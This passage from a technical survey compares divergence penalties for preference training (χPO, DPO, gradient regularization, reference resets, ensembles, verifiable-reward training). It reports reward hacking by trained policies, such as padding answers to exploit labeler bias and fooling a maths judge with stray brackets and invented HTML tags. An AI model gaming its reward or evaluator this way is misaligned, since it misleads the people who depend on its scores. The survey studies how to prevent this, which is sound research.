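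Chi-squared needs neither the pessimistic correction nor the exponential factor. With the halved chi-squared penalty, the regularized objective is

E_ref[u·r] − (β/2)·E_ref[(u − 1)²],

which is quadratic in u. If the fitted reward is off by e, the policy it produces loses at most Var_ref(e)/(2β) on this objective. The variance is under the reference policy, where the data are plentiful, so coverage doesn't appear at all. Zhao and colleagues prove a result of this kind for every f-divergence whose f is strongly convex, which includes chi-squared but not reverse KL.

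Converting the guarantee to gold reward makes it depend on coverage again. The shortfall against a comparator is then at most Var_ref(e)/(2β) plus β/2 times the comparator's chi-squared divergence χ², and the best β reduces this bound to √(Var_ref(e)·χ²). This is essentially the χPO bound, for a method with an explicit reward model.

Zhao and colleagues tested the predicted contrast in small simulations and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With a reverse KL penalty, the error depended on how well the reference policy covered the best actions, although on MNIST this dependence weakened as the dataset grew. With a chi-squared penalty, coverage made little difference once the dataset was moderately large. Each error was again a shortfall in the method's own regularized objective.

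### When the policy can collect new comparisons

All of these guarantees assume a fixed dataset. If new comparisons can be collected during training, they can test whether the responses the policy favors are overrated, which reduces the need for pessimism. Wu and colleagues analyze this online setting for a broad class of f-divergences that includes reverse KL, forward KL and chi-squared plus KL. The class excludes chi-squared by itself, which can reduce a probability to zero.

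Their main algorithm is optimistic. It adds a bonus to the rewards of uncertain responses, so the policy tries them and the next comparisons correct any error. They prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only like log T for every divergence in the class. The divergence affects the bound through a constant, the largest value of 1/(u·f″(u)) over all responses and candidate rewards. This quantity measures the relative change in a response's density ratio when its reward changes.

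For reverse KL the constant is exactly 1. For forward KL the quantity equals u, so the constant is at least 1 and can be large. For chi-squared plus KL, with the unhalved chi-squared that Wu and colleagues use, the quantity is 1/(1 + 2u). At u = 100 this is 0.005, so a response that has become much more common reacts very little to further errors in its reward. At u = 0.01 it is 0.98. Because the constant is the largest value across responses, a single response that the policy has made much rarer brings it close to 1, and the proven advantage over reverse KL almost disappears.

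In simulations with ten possible actions, both algorithms had a smaller shortfall with chi-squared plus KL than with reverse KL. As in the theorem, each shortfall is measured against the best value of that divergence's own objective, so a smaller shortfall doesn't necessarily mean more gold reward.

### Preferences without an underlying score

The χPO theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a score. But real preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In that case, no response is best. A common goal is then to find the minimax winner, the policy with the highest possible win rate against its toughest opponent.

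Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage isn't enough in this setting. They construct two problems that differ only in people's preferences. In both, the reference policy covers a minimax winner well, with a density ratio of at most 2. Yet for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, on at least one of the two problems some opponent beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average. Identifying a winning response requires knowing how it fares against other responses, and the dataset may contain no comparisons with the one that matters.

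The limit applies to every algorithm, so it doesn't favor reverse KL over chi-squared. Huang and colleagues recover a guarantee with an iterative version of χPO, which fits a model of the preferences and then repeatedly improves the policy against itself. The guarantee requires the data to cover an opponent that is nearly the best response to whatever policy the learner ends up with.

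## Why the guarantees do not predict measured overoptimization

The χPO theorem bounds how far the trained policy can fall short of a comparator policy. When calculated for the dataset from the χPO experiment, the bound exceeds the largest possible reward, even with the reference policy as the comparator, so it is true but uninformative.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Reverse KL is at most log(1 + chi-squared), so a comparator's coverage coefficient C is at least exp(KL). Huang and colleagues trained on n = 92,900 preference pairs. The table gives the shortfall as √(C/n), assuming gold rewards between 0 and 1 and omitting every other factor in the theorem.

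| Comparator's reverse KL | Smallest possible C | √(C/n) | Pairs needed to bring √(C/n) to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.003 | 100 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.04 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.49 | 2.2 million |
| 20 | 485 million | 72 | 49 billion |

Even this generous version is of little use at 10 nats and no use at 20. Real policies drift that far. Gao and colleagues' best-of-60,000 run comes to 10 nats by the standard formula, and their reinforcement learning policies drifted much further. Amini and colleagues' film-review model moved only 6.76 nats, but even so its C is 860 or more.

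The theorem's C is calculated for the comparator, though, and the trained policy may have drifted further from the reference policy. The comparator is the reference policy itself, with C = 1, when the aim is to show that training can't end below its starting point, but it must be the policy at the peak to rule out a decline from there. Some good comparators are also well covered. When responses rarely tie, best-of-N has a C of N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses by gold reward therefore has a C of about 500, and √(C/n) is only 0.07.

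The factors left out of the table spoil this. A detailed version of the theorem gives explicit constants, and at the β that minimizes the bound they combine to about

77 · V · e^(2R) · √( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

With R = 1, V = 2, C = 1, 95% confidence and a class Π that contains a single policy, the bound is 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering it to 1 would take 3.9 million pairs, and lowering it to 0.1 would take 390 million. A real policy class is much larger. Counting every setting of a billion 16-bit parameters makes log |Π| about 11 billion. A better measure of a network's complexity would give a far smaller value, but the theorem doesn't include one.

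The factor e^(2R) also grows quickly. If the best response to a prompt beats the worst 99% of the time, R is at least log 99, or about 4.6, so e^(2R) is at least about 9,800. Because n, the number of pairs, is under a square root, this factor multiplies the number of pairs needed by at least about 96 million.

Some dependence on C is unavoidable in the worst case. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that for any method that selects responses using a reference policy and an imperfect reward model, there are cases with a shortfall of at least ¼·ε·√C, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference responses. At 10 nats and ε = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.37. They note that their bounds may be conservative because average squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality.

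### Coverage measured in trained models

A large average KL can also make a comparator look harder to match than it is. The earlier policy, with a reverse KL of 1 on 990 prompts and 101 on the other 10, has a C of at least (e^101)/100, which is too large for a useful guarantee. But a comparator that copies this policy on the 990 prompts and follows the reference policy on the rest loses at most 1% of the reward range, and its C could be below 3. The theorem holds for all comparators at once, so it holds for this one. The usefulness of the guarantee therefore depends on how many of a policy's responses have very large density ratios.

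Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured a share of this kind in *The Coverage Principle*. Their coverage profile is the probability that a response drawn from the training data's distribution is at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the trained model. They trained models on a synthetic graph-reasoning task and tracked the profile and the KL divergence from the data. At the end of training, KL was proportional to sequence length, while the profile did not depend on length. KL improved steadily during training, but the profile sometimes got worse. For large N, the profile was a better predictor than KL of whether at least one of N sampled answers would be correct.

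They also prove that the profile is at most KL / log(N/e). For a KL of 10 nats and N = 1,000, this bound is 1.7, which is no constraint because a probability cannot exceed 1. A policy with a KL of 10 nats can therefore have almost all of its density ratios above 1,000, or few of them.

These measurements show how well a model covers its training data, whereas the χPO bound depends on how well the preference data cover a comparator. But a developer can easily compute the same kind of profile for a preference-trained policy by sampling responses and counting how many have a density ratio above N. Counting avoids the noise of estimating chi-squared, because one enormous ratio counts no more than any other ratio above N.

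Coverage can also improve during training if the developer keeps collecting comparisons. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes DPO trained on new pairs from the current policy. With large enough batches, each update produces a policy that covers the target better, which makes the next update more accurate. Total drift from the original reference is then the wrong number to use in a bound. If a policy reaches 20 nats from the reference in steps of 5 nats, with new labels after each step, the smallest possible C at each step is 148 instead of 485 million.

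### The assumptions in a language model

The χPO theorem also depends on several conditions that ordinary training doesn't meet or that nobody can check. The policy class must contain the policy that maximizes the gold reward minus the penalty. A large network can probably come close, but a developer can't verify this without knowing the gold reward. Fine-tuning may reach only a small part of the class.

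The assumption of bounded implicit rewards matters because χPO's loss depends only on differences in u + log u between responses in the dataset. If training lowers u + log u by the same amount for all of a prompt's responses in the data, the loss stays the same, but those responses become less likely. The freed probability can go to any response outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues show the same problem in DPO with an example where A is preferred to B in one label and B to A in another. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B minimizes the loss, and so does one that always gives an unseen third response. When they trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a tree, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data.

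Under χPO, the assumption rules this out by limiting every density ratio to below about 1 + V/β. Huang and colleagues clip reward differences inside the loss, but that affects only pairs in the dataset. They acknowledge that enforcing the limit across the whole policy class may be impractical because it would require checking all pairs of responses. A developer can still detect some violations by measuring reverse KL, which the limit implies is at most log(1 + V/β), or 6.0 nats with V = 2 and β = 0.005.

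The algorithm in the experiment also differs from the one in the theorem. Large density ratios sometimes made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced u + log u with u^α + γ log u and added some clipping. In a small grid search at a fixed β, they chose α from ¼ and 1, and γ from 0.1 and 1. DPO has no such parameters, so the search for χPO was larger than the table of six settings shows. Their list of settings gives 1.25 or 2, apparently for 1 + α, so five of the six runs would have used α = ¼.

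That is a much weaker penalty than chi-squared. In the earlier example, where labelers prefer a response 75% of the time and β = 0.005, the theorem's version can fit the preference by making the response 215 times as likely. With α = ¼ and γ = 0.1, the response has to become about 2.3 billion times as likely. Huang and colleagues say that similar guarantees hold for the weaker penalties, with slower improvement as data grow. But most of the robustness they measured is not direct evidence for the chi-squared theorem.

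The pairs in that experiment did not come from the reference policy either, since the comparisons date from 2020 and the Pythia models from 2023. The penalty therefore measured distance from Pythia, while the reward information was most reliable for responses similar to the older models' summaries. A response that is common under Pythia but absent from the data would have had a density ratio near 1 and almost no penalty.

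Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, write that preference data usually come from earlier policies or a mixture of them. Their version of the ε√C bound on reward error covers changes in both the prompts and the responses, and splits √C into one factor for each. If coding questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts and 50% of the prompts in use, the prompt factor is about 5, even when the policy hasn't changed.

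Real preferences can deviate from the Bradley–Terry model without being circular. Suppose half of the labelers see a gap of 4 points between A and B and another 4 between B and C, while the other half choose at random. Overall, A beats B 74% of the time, and B beats C equally often. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, but the true figure is 75%. Collecting more labels would not help, because no single set of scores fits all three rates.

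The theorem describes the policy that exactly minimizes the loss. In practice the best checkpoint often comes much earlier in training, as it did in Rafailov and colleagues' runs with a small β. Among models of the same size, they found no discernible relationship between win rate and either the training loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward. Huang and colleagues also analyze a version with a separate reward model, where the bound includes an extra term for incomplete policy optimization, but nobody knows how large that term is for a language model.

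β is hard to set from the theory, partly because the comparator's C is unknown and partly because the best value is also proportional to V·e^(2R). With V = 2R, raising R from 1 to 4.6 multiplies that value by about 6,000.

### Three sources of failure

Measured overoptimization can come from too little data, training dynamics or systematic bias in the labels. The χPO theorem covers only the first. Huang and colleagues say that the objective and the optimization landscape also affect how far quality falls, and that they focus on the statistical problem.

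The error in the four-response example with a missing comparison comes entirely from too little data. Sampling more pairs from the reference policy reduces this kind of error, and a chi-squared penalty limits its effect while pairs are still too few.

Training dynamics can cause failure even when the data are adequate. A gradient step that raises the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of many others, because the same parameters determine all of them. The order of the examples, the learning rate and the stopping point affect which policy training reaches, and a theorem about the exact minimizer doesn't account for these effects.

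Labelling bias doesn't shrink with more data. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's answers are padded, and labelers overrate padding by 0.5 points. With unlimited labels, the reward model learns this preference perfectly. The theorem defines the gold reward as whatever reward generated the labels, so a policy that always pads counts as a success. A chi-squared penalty offers little protection, since padding every answer requires a density ratio of only 10. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on reward error still holds if ε includes the bias, but ε then never falls below 0.16, and the bound for this policy equals the 0.5 points it loses.

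Existing experiments mix these sources in different proportions. Gao and colleagues took noiseless labels from the same gold model that judged the policies, which rules out labelling bias but not the other two. The χPO experiment used human labels but judged the policies with GPT-4o, so any systematic disagreement between people and GPT-4o counted as overoptimization.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested best-of-n on GSM8K with an open reward model, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. Accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, so training dynamics can't be the only cause of overoptimization. Their own method uses rejection sampling to apply a chi-squared penalty, and its accuracy did not fall in the same way. This agrees with their theory, but it doesn't show that chi-squared is better than reverse KL. Accuracy would also level off under rejection sampling from the exponential tilt at a fixed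 β, because the target doesn't change as the number of samples grows.

### Can a loose bound still rank methods?

Defenders of chi-squared can reply that a bound may be far too large and still rank the methods correctly. If the same loose constants multiply the bounds for DPO and χPO, they cancel when the bounds are compared, and the dependence on coverage remains. The exact calculation for the four-response example supports this reply, since χPO's advantage there involves no loose constants.

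An upper bound only limits how badly a method can do. On real data, DPO's bound might be loose by a factor of a million and χPO's by a factor of a thousand, and then we could not use the ranking of the bounds to rank the policies. The constructed failures of DPO show that the ranking is right for some problems, but whether real preference data resemble those problems has to be tested empirically.

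An experiment could test this by varying coverage and dataset size separately:

1. Fine-tune three copies of a model with about a billion parameters so that a chosen feature, such as a worked example, appears in 10%, 1% or 0.1% of answers. Each copy is the reference policy for its own runs. A policy that always uses the feature then has a C of at least 10, 100 or 1,000.
2. Draw 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs from each reference policy. Label them with a gold reward model, choosing winners at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The labels then have no systematic bias.
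3. Train with DPO and with the theorem's version of χPO, using six values of β and three seeds for each. This makes 324 runs.
4. Compare gold reward at several fixed values of reverse KL from each run's own reference policy, both at the best checkpoint and after the loss has stopped falling.

If the statistical theory explains real failures, χPO's advantage should grow as the feature gets rarer and shrink as the dataset grows. It should also depend mainly on C/n, so a feature at 1% with 10,000 pairs should give about the same result as one at 0.1% with 100,000 pairs. If the advantage instead changes with the learning rate and stopping point but barely changes with the number of pairs, training dynamics are the more likely cause. Repeating some runs with a length bonus added to the gold scores used for labelling, but not to those used for the final evaluation, would show how much each penalty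 helps against biased labels.

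## Regularizers that do not replace the divergence

If training dynamics or labelling bias cause much of the damage, changing the training procedure or the reward might improve the reward–drift frontier even where a new divergence does not. The length penalty and capped rewards from earlier sections are simple attempts at this. Other methods penalize steep gradients, reset the reference policy, add a supervised loss, train against a worst-case reward, or combine several reward models.

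### Penalizing steep gradients

A policy can earn a high proxy reward on a sharp peak, where a small change to its parameters would lose much of the reward, or on a flat plateau. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that exploits tend to lie on sharp peaks. Their method drops the KL penalty and maximizes

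J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Near a peak, the gradient is roughly the curvature times the distance from the top. If a parameter is off by 0.1, the gradient is 10 at a peak with a curvature of 100 and 0.1 at a peak with a curvature of 1. The penalty squares these values, so it pushes training away from sharp peaks. To estimate the push, the training code computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses and measures the change. In one setup, the penalty added 0.09 seconds per step, compared with 7.4 seconds for generating the responses.

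The gradient is zero at the top of a peak, however sharp the peak is, so a gradient penalty doesn't change which policy is optimal. Without a KL term, the optimal policy still gives only the responses with the highest proxy reward. If gradient regularization reduces overoptimization, it must do so by changing the path training takes and where it stops.

Ackermann and colleagues explain in three steps why flat regions should keep the reward model accurate:

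1. On a flat maximum, small changes to the parameters barely alter the average proxy reward.
2. Small changes to the parameters also change the responses slightly, so similar responses must have similar proxy rewards.
3. If similar responses also have similar true rewards, then any two similar responses with very different proxy rewards reveal an error. A policy on a flat maximum produces fewer such pairs.

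They quantify the last step. Suppose the true rewards of similar responses differ by at most ℓ. Let p be the probability that two responses from the policy are similar but differ in proxy reward by more than K, where K > ℓ. Then the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's responses is at least 2p(σ(K) − σ(ℓ))² higher than the true reward's. With K = 2, ℓ = 0.2 and p = 0.1, the difference is at least about 0.022.

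This proves that a reward model must be inaccurate where there are many sharp pairs, but not that it is accurate where there are few. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor a flat region where the reward model is wrong. A bias towards padding might be an error of this kind, if each added sentence raises the score only a little. The proof also assumes continuous responses with normally distributed noise, which text doesn't have.

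They tested the idea on Reddit summaries by having a gold reward model label pairs of responses sampled during training. Once the proxy reward had levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness of the policy and the proxy's loss on these pairs fell together. With strong gradient regularization, the loss fell below its starting value, which they did not see with a KL penalty. But the loss also depends on how hard the pairs are to tell apart, so a lower loss doesn't always mean a more accurate reward model.

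### Results against a tuned KL penalty

The main comparison used Qwen 2.5 policies and AlpacaFarm instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the preference pairs and judged the final answers against reference answers. The table gives win rates with early stopping.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
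| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues made a real effort to tune the KL baseline for the two smaller models. They tried five values of β from 0.03 to 0.15, and the best value for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.1, lay inside that range. They list only three values of γ for these models but report a best value, 0.03, that isn't among them, so they probably tried more than they list. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The largest gain, 6.4 points, came at 3 billion parameters, where they tried only two values of β.

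In three runs of the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. Reference resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model. The comparison doesn't compare policies at equal drift, so it supports a higher peak for gradient regularization but doesn't show whether its frontier is also higher.

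The method also helped when the reward came from a small judge model that scored answers to maths problems. Without regularization, a policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularization. The KL baseline was not well tuned here, because Ackermann and colleagues reused one value of β from the earlier experiments. They also reused γ, but tried two learning rates for gradient regularization.

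### Why resetting the reference is more than a smaller β

Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy, which in theory amounts to dividing β by the number of rounds. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, comparing β = 0.3 with resets every 200 steps against β = 0.06 without resets. After 1,200 steps the two runs had roughly the same proxy reward, as the theory predicts, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward. (Six rounds had finished by then, so the exact match would have been 0.05.)

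They also plotted gold reward against KL from the initial policy. Resets did better than every fixed β they tried, which is direct evidence of a higher frontier. The next table gives win rates against reference summaries, scored by the gold reward model.

| Policy | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
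| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, the fixed penalty was tested at six values of β between 0.03 and 0.08. This range is narrow, but the 16-point gap is much larger than the gaps between tuned methods in most of the experiments so far. Resets made no difference to the strongest policy. They didn't help DPO either, and Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

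They attribute the gain to flatness. If ordinary gradient descent continues after the reward has levelled off, it drifts towards flatter regions, and the next round's penalty then keeps the policy near the region it reached. Longer rounds gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL, which fits this account. But in a separate test on the same Pythia model and task, the best run with an explicit gradient penalty scored 58.4%, apparently on the same measure. That is lower than even the ordinary KL penalty's score. The test used one seed and may have trained for a different number of steps, but it suggests that resets do something besides flattening the gradient.

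The form of the KL penalty is another possible explanation. Ackermann and colleagues put a standard library's KL estimate in the loss. If the estimate was k3, the usual choice for GRPO, the penalty acted like forward KL, and the equivalence between resets and a smaller β no longer holds. One round of forward KL gives a density ratio of 1/(1 − w), where w is the scaled reward from the earlier table of divergences. Five rounds, each with one-fifth the scaled reward, give roughly (1 − w/5)^(−5), and with more rounds this approaches e^w, the ratio under reverse KL. At w = 0.9, one round gives 10, five rounds give about 2.7, and reverse KL gives 2.46. Resets may therefore have helped partly by making a forward KL penalty behave more like reverse KL, which increases the probability of the highest-scoring responses less. Repeating the experiment with k1 in the reward would test this.

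Either explanation contradicts the sceptic's premise that equal drift gives equal gold reward. If flatness explains the gain, two runs with the same ideal policy can reach different gold rewards because they take different paths. If the form of the penalty explains the gain, the divergence matters, but the evidence favors reverse KL over forward KL and does not cover chi-squared.

Path dependence also complicates tests of chi-squared, because its gradient differs from that of reverse KL. A gap in gold reward at equal drift could come from the training path instead of the shape of the optimum. Training with each penalty at several learning rates and for several lengths would show whether the gap persists.

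Changing the training algorithm doesn't always move the frontier. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) replaced PPO with a method that learns the value of each token, and varied the KL coefficient for both. The two methods had very similar curves of reward against KL on summarization and dialogue. However, the plots apparently show the reward that the policies trained on. Two algorithms that both optimize well should have similar curves for this proxy reward, as the runs with and without resets did, but they could still differ in gold reward.

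### A supervised loss as pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add an ordinary supervised loss to DPO, so that the policy also learns to imitate good responses. They derive it from a game in which an adversary chooses the reward function. The policy maximizes the smallest value, over all reward functions r, of

η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r).

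L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on the preference pairs, η is a weight, and "base" is a distribution of responses that the data cover well. Contradicting the comparisons increases L(r), but the adversary can lower the reward of responses unlike any in the data with little effect on L(r). The policy therefore gains little from such responses, which is a form of pessimism.

Training a language model against an adversary would be difficult, so they reverse the order and choose the reward function first. The best policy is then the exponential tilt, and substituting DPO's formula for the reward leaves

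DPO loss − ηβ · E_base[ log π(y | x) ].

The added term can change the direction of training, while changing β only rescales the gradient from each pair. If the only comparison in the data is one in which A beats B, the DPO loss allows an unseen response C to have half of the probability, but the added term moves all of the probability to A.

If the base responses come from the reference policy, the added term is forward KL plus a constant. The method then comes close to adding a second divergence, though one that barely penalizes a rare exploit.

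Reversing the order of the game is valid only if the set of reward functions is convex or nearly so, meaning that for any two functions it also contains their average or something just as good. Huang and colleagues extend their four-response example to two prompts to construct a counterexample in which the set lacks this property. The set contains only two reward functions, which differ on the two rare responses and fit the data equally well if neither response appears, as happens in at least 6% of datasets. The supervised term can't break the tie, because the reference policy gives both responses the same probability. The method can therefore end up with the policy that favors the bad response, whatever the term's weight.

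If β is at most 1/(2 log n), where n is the number of preference pairs, this policy does worse than always giving the reliable response, by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. With a larger β, the shortfall is still at least of order 1/log n, because the policy stays too close to the reference on the other prompt. χPO's shortfall is of order 1/√n. Halving 1/√n takes four times as much data, while halving 1/log n requires squaring the number of pairs, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

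A convex set would also contain the average of the two functions, which gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5. The supervised term favors this average because the resulting policy stays closer to the reference policy in forward KL. As β goes to zero, that policy gets a reward of 0.5 on this prompt, the same as the reliable response. Neural networks don't form a convex set, but a large network might still represent the average. The counterexample therefore shows that the guarantee can fail, but not how often it does in language models.

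The experiments do little to settle this. Liu, Lu and colleagues trained two chat models with about 7 billion parameters and tuned η on held-out data, but kept β the same as in the DPO baseline. GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 comparisons, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points. Preferred responses also kept a higher probability than under DPO, but the added term raises that probability directly, so this is weak evidence of less overoptimization.

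### The worst reward that fits the proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng also use an adversary, but theirs may choose any reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. Let P be how far the policy's average proxy reward lies above the reference policy's, in standard deviations. In the same units, the adversary can hold the policy's gain in true reward down to

r · P − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − P² ),

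where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The quantity χ² − P² measures the part of the policy's drift that doesn't follow the proxy. The adversary's reward must partly agree with the proxy, but the rest of it can point directly against this remaining drift.

For any given P, the expression is largest when chi-squared is smallest. A policy that maximizes it exactly is therefore also optimal under an ordinary chi-squared penalty at some β, so the method in effect chooses β automatically. Its gain over the earlier chi-squared method in simulated environments must have come from a different penalty strength, better estimates of the density ratios or the path of training.

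The automatic choice can work well in the three-response example where C is a rare exploit. The method picks the best chi-squared policy, which has a gold reward of 0.94, for any assumed r up to about 0.995. Above that, it picks the policy that always gives C, so like the earlier method it fails if the developer overestimates r.

### Better reward models at equal KL

Improving the proxy is the least surprising way to raise the frontier, since Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models raised it. Best-of-n sampling tests this cleanly, because KL at a given n is the same for every reward model and there is no β to tune. *APLOT* (2025) trains a reward model to separate preferred from rejected responses by a margin that adapts during training. On 300 unfamiliar prompts, scored by a 27-billion-parameter gold reward model, its gold score kept rising over the whole range of KL. When a 7-billion-parameter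 model generated the answers, the gold scores of several other reward models levelled off or declined beyond a KL of 2 (n of about 19).

Ensembles instead combine several imperfect reward models. As Dai and colleagues explain, taking the lowest score protects the policy as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, this allowed a much smaller β without overoptimization. But a labelling bias towards padding would probably affect every model, so even the lowest score would be too high.

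An ensemble also has to run every member on every response. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested both approaches over four rounds of training, with new comparisons from the current policy in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most settings had eight seeds. They grouped results by KL before averaging gold reward, so they compared methods at equal drift. However, they fixed β at 0.0001, so they didn't test whether a tuned KL penalty would have done as well.

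Overoptimization shrank over successive rounds but never disappeared. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds to train each new reward model greatly increased gold reward, so fresh data may matter more than how a developer combines the reward models. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was robust, while runs that continued from a later policy often failed to recover from early overoptimization. In those runs the KL penalty measured drift from the new starting point, much as it does after a reference reset, so a reset can also preserve an exploit the policy has already learned.

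## Evidence from training on automatically checked answers

In mathematics and code, a program can often check whether an answer is right, so training doesn't need a learned reward. In this setup, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward is typically 1 for an answer that passes the check and 0 otherwise. Much of the recent argument about divergences concerns this kind of training, where the main worry is lost diversity. A trained model may solve more problems than the original model on the first try, but fewer when both get many tries.

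### Pass@k and lost solutions

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. To estimate it, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and average this over problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of k-answer subsets that contain no correct answer.

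Suppose a reference policy solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time, while a trained policy always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest. Training has raised pass@1 from 10% to 50%, but pass@16 has fallen from 81% to 50%. The reward was accurate and the policy earns more of it, so this isn't overoptimization. The objective is average accuracy, with no extra reward for keeping a small chance of solving hard problems.

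Pass@k also measures variety only indirectly. On a single problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one answer is correct. A policy that stops using nine of its ten correct methods and always uses the tenth has a perfect pass@k on that problem. Keeping the other nine helps only if they would have solved other problems.

Under any f-divergence penalty, an ideal policy is at least as likely as the reference policy to answer each training problem correctly, so its pass@k on those problems is no lower. If a trained model's pass@k drops below the reference policy's, the cause must be imperfect training or poor transfer to new problems.

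### The case for forward KL and Jensen–Shannon

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame reverse KL for the drop in pass@k and propose forward KL or Jensen–Shannon instead. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Bird, a set of database-query problems, then tested it on Bird, on Spider, another query benchmark, and on maths. The maths score is the average pass@k over six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

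| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Maths, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird itself, reverse KL had about the same pass@16 as forward KL and Jensen–Shannon. The large gaps were on tasks outside the training data, where reverse KL did no better than no penalty. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on maths had an average pass@k of 68.0 with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon.

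However, the new methods change more than the divergence. Before training, Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem and separated out the problems that the model nearly always solved, which for Llama meant at least six correct answers out of eight. Training applied only the divergence penalty to these problems, using stored answers from the reference policy, and only the reward to the rest. The reverse KL baseline instead applied its penalty to the problems the model was learning to solve. With forward KL, the penalty on stored answers amounts to ordinary supervised training on them, and Li and colleagues describe it as a form of rehearsal.

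This split itself has a large effect. When they used every problem for both purposes, Jensen–Shannon's pass@16 rose to 76.6 on Bird and 90.3 on Spider, but its single-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4, below GRPO without a penalty. A run that applied reverse KL to the same stored answers would show how much the choice of divergence adds.

Li and colleagues' runs with α-divergences, which lie between reverse and forward KL, come closer to isolating the effect of the divergence. Pass@16 on Spider was 80.1 at α = 0.2, 82.5 at 0.5 and 83.6 at 0.8, compared with 85.7 for forward KL. But these penalties differ in strength even at the same coefficient. If a stored answer has become 100 times less likely, the gradient that raises its probability again has a weight of 0.08 at α = 0.2 and 1 under forward KL. A larger coefficient might therefore close much of the gap.

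They tuned the reverse KL baseline on Bird only, and chose a coefficient of 0.01 because with values above 0.02 the model learned no better than it did with an algorithm without a penalty. That criterion favors accuracy on the training task over pass@k. For Jensen–Shannon, they tried coefficients up to 0.2, and pass@16 rose with each increase.

A stronger reverse KL penalty can preserve more solutions. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They drew 256 samples for each of 200 test problems. GRPO without a penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the reference policy but a lower pass@k from k = 16 onward. With a reverse KL coefficient of 0.1, only three problems became unsolvable, although fewer became easy. The researchers tested only this one strong setting, so a full sweep might have found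 a better compromise.

### What the ideal policy keeps

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the direction of the KL penalty matters less than its strength and the scale of the rewards. The penalty helps define the target distribution that training aims for. The usual intuition that reverse KL concentrates on one kind of answer while forward KL covers them all comes from a different problem, fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a target with several peaks.

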